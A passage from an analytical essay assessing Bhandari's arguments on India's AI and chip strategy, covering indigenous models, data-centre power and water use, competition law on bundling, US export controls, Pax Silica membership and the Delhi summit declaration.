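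India's newest models are better evidence against him. In November 2026 the IndiaAI Mission released EKA-1, which covers 22 Indian languages and English, and two small models called Dhīr that can run offline on a phone. Officials said subsidised computing had made them possible, according to IANS's *IndiaAI Mission releases 2 indigenous AI foundation models* (2026). Three weeks later the government launched Chariot-1, a language model and a speech model that a start-up trained from scratch in India. Its developers built a shared alphabet for 12 Indian scripts, which lets the model process Indian text in up to 2.5 times fewer units than OpenAI's system, according to IANS's *Govt launches indigenous Chariot-1 AI foundation models under IndiaAI Mission* (2026).

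Bhandari draws the line too sharply when he says that "compute purchased is not the same as capability built". Indian teams used bought chips to learn how to train models, and no foreign company can switch off a Dhīr model on somebody's phone. But these systems are small. Chariot-1 has about 11 billion parameters, the numbers adjusted during training, according to Faisal (2026) in *India Unveils Chariot-1, Its First Homegrown Foundation Models for 11 Languages*. They could keep a crop-advice service running if access to foreign models ended, but they could not replace Mythos. Training their successors will also take more imported GPUs.

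Building more data centres can strain power and water supplies. India's data-centre capacity rose from 375 megawatts in 2020 to about 1,575 in 2026, and the sector may need 17 gigawatts of power by 2031–32, according to Indiablooms' *Minister reveals India’s data centre capacity explodes* (2026). Adarsh Ranjan, a colleague of Bhandari's who also wrote for Singh and colleagues, warns that most data centres are in Mumbai, Delhi, Chennai and other cities that are already short of water. He expects the sector's water use to rise from 150 billion litres in 2025 to 358 billion in 2030. Households could also have to pay for new grid connections through their electricity bills.

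Bhandari concedes most of this. He calls energy and water constraints "real risks" and describes the capital sums as daunting, with $400 billion for American AI data centres in 2025 alone. He treats these as reasons to choose carefully which parts of the infrastructure to own. That is reasonable as far as it goes, because Ranjan's figures count against large data centres more than against an interposer plant, and an India full of AI applications would need data centres too. Bhandari's most practical idea on capital is in his June article, where he asks whether the second phase of the semiconductor mission could encourage factories to use refurbished machines. ASML has resold more than 600 of them.

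### Bundled models and competition law

Bhandari's warning about bundling also concerns the application layer. Even if foreign models stay available, an Indian developer with only one product could struggle against companies that bundle AI with other products.

Bhandari had worked on this subject before he wrote about AI. *Assessing the “New” Approach to Antitrust Law* (Bhandari, 2024) introduced a series on a proposed Indian law that would ban certain practices by the largest digital platforms without waiting for proof of harm. He accepted that digital markets tend to "tip" until only a few companies are left, but asked whether practices such as bundling also had benefits.

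In *Assessing the Nine Anticompetitive Practices Under the Draft Digital Competition Bill*, Bhandari (2025) wrote that bundling is "not always a bad thing" and objected that the draft would condemn a large platform's bundle even if the platform was simply more efficient. He explained an American test using the example of a company that sells two medical services for ₹100 each, or both for ₹150. The test applies the whole ₹50 discount to the service that a smaller rival also sells, which brings its effective price down to ₹50. A rival that can provide the service for ₹40 can still compete, but a rival whose costs are ₹60 cannot, and then the discount may be unlawful.

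Even this fairly permissive test could catch some AI bundles. If a telecom operator sells a phone plan for ₹300 and an AI subscription for ₹200, then offers both for ₹300, the AI is effectively free, and no rival can match that without losing money. Bhandari does not work through such a case in 2026 or call for a new law, so his warning is compatible with his earlier view that regulators should judge bundles one at a time.

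All three articles in the series acknowledge funding from Google India and Amazon's Indian marketplace business, and say that the views are Bhandari's own. The proposed law would have applied to both corporate groups, and both sell AI services. The funding does not make his arguments wrong, and his 2026 warning conflicts with the interests of companies like these.

Nayyar (2026) has a similar worry but reaches the opposite conclusion, that India should revive the draft law because of big technology companies' power over the AI supply chain. Bhandari would instead have the Competition Commission use its existing powers, including temporary orders that stop a practice while a case continues. The dispute is largely about whether the Commission can act quickly enough. Bhandari (2025), in *Assessing the Need for a New Draft Digital Competition Bill*, found that the Commission dealt with no more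 than three cases a year involving such orders, and that one appeal involving Google had been pending for six years. If the Commission handles AI bundles at that pace, the market could tip toward a dominant company long before it reaches a decision.

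## Where does Bhandari place India between the United States, China and the Global South?

Bhandari places India closer to the United States than to China, but he doesn't want it to depend on either. He welcomed India's entry into the American-led Pax Silica and predicted that India would keep hedging. He says much less about the Global South, and he leaves open how India can seek bargaining power through an American-led group while also leading poorer countries. India has managed both so far, partly because it hasn't had to do much in either role.

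### The worry in 2023

In October 2022 the United States restricted sales of advanced chip technology to China, which it suspected of using civilian technology for military purposes. Bhandari argued in November 2023 that the controls could also affect India, though it was not a target. Japan and the Netherlands, which also sell this technology, had followed the United States with controls that did not name China. Their officials could require a licence for a sale to any country, so Indian buyers would depend on those officials' discretion.

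He also warned Indians not to expect export controls to bring the kind of windfall that US tariffs on China had brought to Vietnam. Tariffs make Chinese products more expensive, so factories elsewhere can win the orders, whereas export controls cut off products that often have no substitute. China was also adding its own controls. In July 2023 it began to require licences for exports of gallium and germanium, which chipmakers need, and in October it told exporters of synthetic graphite, a battery material, to document who would use it.

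Bhandari advised India to make sure that nobody used it as a route for sending restricted goods to third parties. There were already concerns that sanctioned Russian entities had obtained microchips that way, and Indian customs officers often cannot tell what such goods are or where they are going. He also thought India should press for better access while relations with Washington were good. The two governments had opened a Strategic Trade Dialogue that year, and members of Congress had introduced bills to speed up arms sales to India and ease exports of high-performance computers.

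The warning about rerouting has proved more accurate than the optimism about Washington. Fourteen months later, the United States put India among the countries whose chip purchases it planned to limit.

### What Tier 2 meant

The Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule in January 2025, in its last days. The rule sorted the world into three groups. Close allies could buy AI chips almost freely, and countries under a US arms embargo, including China and Russia, remained shut out. India was in the large middle group, or Tier 2. Carnegie Endowment's *The Trump Administration May Be About to Repeal the AI Diffusion Rule* (2025) explains the limits there in terms of Nvidia's H100, a widely used AI chip:

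- A company could import about 1,700 H100s a year, or their equivalent, without a licence.
- A country could import up to 50,000 between 2025 and 2027, or 100,000 if its government signed an agreement with Washington.
- Data-centre companies that met strict security and reporting standards could exceed these caps. But a big cloud provider with trusted status could put no more than 7 per cent of its AI computing power in any one middle-group country.

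Bhandari wrote in March 2026 that Tier 2 had put India's access on a "license-only basis". This overstates the restriction, since the 1,700 H100s a year allowed without a license are more than most research labs or start-ups need. The country cap was the bigger obstacle. If all 100,000 GPUs in India's target were as powerful as an H100, they would have used up even the doubled cap. The Carnegie Endowment article predicted that India would reach its limit quickly and recommended raising it.

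The caps never stopped an Indian purchase. Companies had until 15 May 2025 to comply, but on 13 May the Commerce Department announced that it would not enforce the rule and planned to rescind it.

The list of favoured countries may still help to explain Bhandari's interest in hardware. Bhandari says the eighteen countries on it accounted for most of the world's AI data-centre capacity. Each was also a member of the Five Eyes intelligence alliance, a close NATO ally or a major semiconductor hub. India won't join Five Eyes or become a close NATO ally, which leaves becoming a semiconductor hub. But a sizeable chip industry did not guarantee a place on the list, because Israel has one and was in the middle group with India.

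### Was the rule really gone?

In March, Bhandari wrote that the United States had rescinded the rule in May 2025. By July he had seen a decision by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, and he said the rescission had not formally taken effect. He was right, but he mixes up two things in his explanation.

Senator Elizabeth Warren had asked GAO whether Commerce's announcement counted as a rule under the Congressional Review Act, which requires agencies to send new rules to Congress before they take effect. GAO's *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026) concluded that the decision to stop enforcing the Diffusion Rule did count. The rescission, however, was only a plan. Commerce told GAO that the Diffusion Rule would stay in the federal code until the department finished repealing it. Bhandari thought that Commerce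 had to submit the rescission to Congress for it to take effect, but Commerce still had to write it.

Commerce had already sent a final rule to White House reviewers on 26 February 2026 and withdrawn it about two weeks later, according to Chemical Facility Security News' *BIS Withdraws AI Action Plan Final Rule* (2026).

In July, Bhandari asked what would happen if a future administration brought back the Diffusion Rule. The rule was still on the books then, so an administration could have simply started enforcing it. Commerce removed most of it on 19 November, as Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains, so an administration would now have to write a new rule.

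But that needn't take long, since the public first saw the November rule three days before it took effect, and the comment period came afterwards. The same rule requires licences for advanced AI chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, with an exception for many American-owned buyers. India is not on that list. The Commerce Department cited the risk that chips sent to the five countries would end up elsewhere.

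Another part of the rule does affect India. Exporters now need a licence if they know their chips will go into a data centre anywhere in the world that provides a large amount of computing power to companies based in China or another arms-embargoed country. If the IndiaAI Mission's suppliers sell spare GPU time abroad, they will have to check who rents it.

Bhandari's 2023 advice is therefore more urgent now. According to the Carnegie Endowment article, controls on South-East Asia could push chip smuggling towards India, among other places. If that happens, the United States could restrict chip exports to India too, whatever other ties the two countries have.

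### Pax Silica as an AI project

Pax Silica began in December 2025 with seven members: the United States, Japan, South Korea, Australia, Britain, Singapore and Israel. Some in India complained that the country had missed its chance to help shape chip supply chains. In January the American ambassador, Sergio Gor, said India would receive an invitation, and India signed the following month.

Bhandari thinks Pax Silica was always more about AI than semiconductors, although Indian newspapers had presented it as a semiconductor club. He points out that the declaration mentions "artificial intelligence" seven times and "semiconductors" once. This is weak evidence, since a text about AI supply chains is partly about chips whatever words it uses. More interestingly, he sees Pax Silica as a way to contain Chinese technology by getting other countries to adopt the American "stack", meaning the chips,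 cloud services and models that AI products run on.

A year after planning to ration chips to India, the United States was offering "trusted partners" access to the full range of AI technology. Bhandari noted that the offer carried no licensing requirements "yet". He also wanted the State Department to avoid coercion, or at least to assure partners that it would not arbitrarily withdraw technology they had adopted.

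Pax Silica members have no such assurance, since the June order on Anthropic's models cut them off along with everyone else. The November chip rule is stronger evidence, because it imposed a new licence requirement on Singapore, a founding member. Being a "trusted partner" under the declaration doesn't exempt a country from export controls.

This makes Bhandari's prediction about hedging look sound. He expects India to avoid crippling dependence on the United States for critical technology. If India keeps Chinese companies out of its AI supply chains, he thinks it will do so for its own reasons, as it did with Huawei's role in its telecoms networks.

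India can't easily break with China. It gets 80 to 90 per cent of its rare earth magnets and related materials from Chinese suppliers, according to Business Standard's *The import factor* (2026). When China imposed export controls on seven rare earths in April 2025, in response to American tariffs, Indian makers of electric vehicles faced production delays. China later resumed magnet exports, but Indian companies had to certify that they would not send the materials on to the United States, which they did. Bhandari had worried in 2023 about India becoming a way around American controls, and China's condition was meant to stop India becoming a way around Chinese ones.

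### Becoming a trusted partner

Bhandari thinks India has its "task cut out" if it wants to count as a trusted partner. India has made progress with its own models and applications, but it has few competitive products in most of the hardware categories that a 2025 American executive order lists as part of the AI stack, including chips, servers, storage and networking. Its computing power comes from Nvidia and Google chips.

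Indian companies may also prefer cheap Chinese equipment to anything their government recommends. For the moment, Bhandari sees an opening because American controls have left China short of chips and chipmaking tools, and Chinese firms are meeting demand at home instead of selling to India. He wants the second phase of the semiconductor mission to finance Indian companies that could fill the gap. Some are already among the world's top ten suppliers of backup power systems and switchgear, which large data centres use.

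He cites another sign of good faith. In their interim trade deal, India and the United States say they "will" set rules of origin, which determine where a product officially comes from. Other American deals only reserve the right to do so. Strict rules would make it harder to pass off Chinese goods as Indian.

Most items on this list would make India more useful to the United States, but not necessarily more trusted. The Carnegie Endowment article suggests what Washington might want from India in return for chips: lower trade barriers, a switch from Russian to American oil and gas, and action against chip smuggling and arms-control violations. Making excellent switchgear wouldn't meet any of these demands. Only the rules of origin and his older advice about rerouting directly address what an American licensing official is likely to worry about.

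### What members have gained

The practical benefits have been modest. At the second Pax Silica summit, in Washington in June 2026, US Under Secretary of State Jacob Helberg announced Pax Pass, a system for checking trusted shipments in advance to speed them up. It will begin with AI-related goods that partners ship through Panama, with $50 million in American aid. He also announced a training programme in advanced manufacturing with Stanford University, according to India Gazette's *Excited to partner India*.

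In November India also signed the San Francisco Declaration, under which members will draw up a joint list of AI technologies and supply chains that need more protection. Pax Silica had grown to 24 signatories, according to Business Standard's *India signs US-led Pax Silica declaration to secure AI supply chains* (2026). The same month, the Quad (India, the United States, Japan and Australia) promised more than $85 million to widen access to trusted AI infrastructure across the Indo-Pacific. The United States added $10 million for recycling critical minerals in India and South-East Asia.

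Even if India received all this money, including the Quad's, it would come to about 1 per cent of what the Indian cabinet approved in July for the second phase of the semiconductor mission. Business Standard found that, by September, a separate Pax Silica Fund had not yet lived up to the enthusiasm of its launch. Helberg was due in India from 5 to 7 December to discuss chips, AI and minerals, according to Free Press Journal's *US Under Secretary Jacob Helberg To Visit India December 5-7* (2026).

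Jeffrey D. Bean, a technology policy fellow at the Observer Research Foundation, doubts that the minerals part of Pax Silica will work. He told Business Standard that if every country tries to escape China's dominance of refining in the same way, they will probably all fail. India has the world's third-largest rare earth reserves but can't refine them at scale, and China has about 90 per cent of global processing capacity. Syed Akbaruddin, a former Indian ambassador to the United Nations, was more favourable. He called Pax Silica a "loose framework" for coordination and said India could not build a secure semiconductor economy by itself.

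Bhandari called the declaration a "good start" in both March and April, and in March he advised against celebrating until the details were clear. That advice still seems about right. He did give one reason for joining early: India's negotiating terms may get worse as frontier AI becomes more important.

### The Delhi declaration

While India was joining an American group, it was also hosting an international summit. Ninety-two countries endorsed the summit's Delhi declaration, including the United States, China, Russia and Britain. In the Carnegie India collection by Singh and colleagues, Nidhi Singh assesses the summit as a whole and Tejas Bharadwaj assesses its treatment of safety.

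Singh sees the declaration as proof that a developing country can "set the terms" of a major international discussion of technology. She describes India as the steward of a "third way" between the big AI powers, with more attention to who benefits from AI and who controls the resources behind it. Bharadwaj notes that the United States and Britain had refused to sign the previous year's declaration in Paris. He takes their signatures in Delhi as a sign that India had succeeded in balancing different approaches.

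The terms of the Delhi text may have suited the United States at least as well as India. The text was voluntary and left out the word "safety", so Washington, which had complained in Paris about excessive regulation, gave up very little by signing. The American delegation still used the summit to reject any global governance of AI.

The Charter for the Democratic Diffusion of AI, a narrower document that promotes wider access to the resources needed to build AI, is a better test of support for the Global South's priorities. Only 25 countries and international organisations endorsed it, even though it is also voluntary.

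The AI Safety Commons could be of more practical use, though it is still only a proposal. Testing a model is expensive, and Bharadwaj notes that it is often restricted to large companies and state-backed institutes. The Commons would help countries that have neither.

### Can India seek leverage and lead the Global South?

Bhandari's own contribution on the Global South is a short passage in his July essay. He writes that India has a tradition of building technology "for development, not leverage". It has shared satellite images after disasters, exported its digital public infrastructure, and supplied vaccines and cheap generic drugs to countries that could not get patented ones. He finds this tradition "genuinely admirable" but says it may not be enough to guide the building of AI infrastructure.

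The Diffusion Rule supports Bhandari's view. Goodwill in Africa does not get Indian companies more GPUs, and the United States put India in Tier 2 even though it had done all these things by January 2025.

One could argue that leverage and leadership fit together, since Pax Silica now includes Argentina, Chile, Costa Rica, El Salvador, Panama, Kazakhstan and the Philippines, and is no longer limited to rich countries. India signed it in the same week as the Delhi declaration, and China still endorsed the Delhi text. A country with bargaining power can also do more for others. If India made hardware that American companies needed, it could negotiate for better access to chips and share the computing power with its neighbours. Its generic drugs were so useful to poor countries because it already had a large pharmaceutical industry.

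The argument against treating India's standing among developing countries as leverage is that leverage comes from being able to withhold something, while India's standing comes largely from a reputation for sharing. Singh and colleagues describe Adalat AI, a tool from Indian courtrooms that is now being tested in African countries. It suits them because it needs few resources and their legal systems resemble India's. Countries can adopt it without worrying about what India might demand later. If India's help came with American conditions on re-export, or with pressure to avoid the cheap Chinese equipment that also tempts Indian companies, other governments would have good reason to be wary.

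The November chip rule shows how this could become awkward. Four of the five countries it singles out (Brazil, Indonesia, Malaysia and Thailand) are the kind of country India hopes to speak for. On the day the Commerce Department filed the rule, Indian newspapers were reporting that India had signed the San Francisco Declaration. India had no part in the rule, but it now belongs to a group led by the US government, which wrote the rule.

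The two roles seem compatible as long as Pax Silica remains a loose framework. The joint list of protected technologies could change that. India can sign up without much harm to its friendships if members use the list only to guard their own factories and laboratories. But if they use it to decide which countries may buy the technologies, India will have to help deny them to others, as the United States once planned to do to India.
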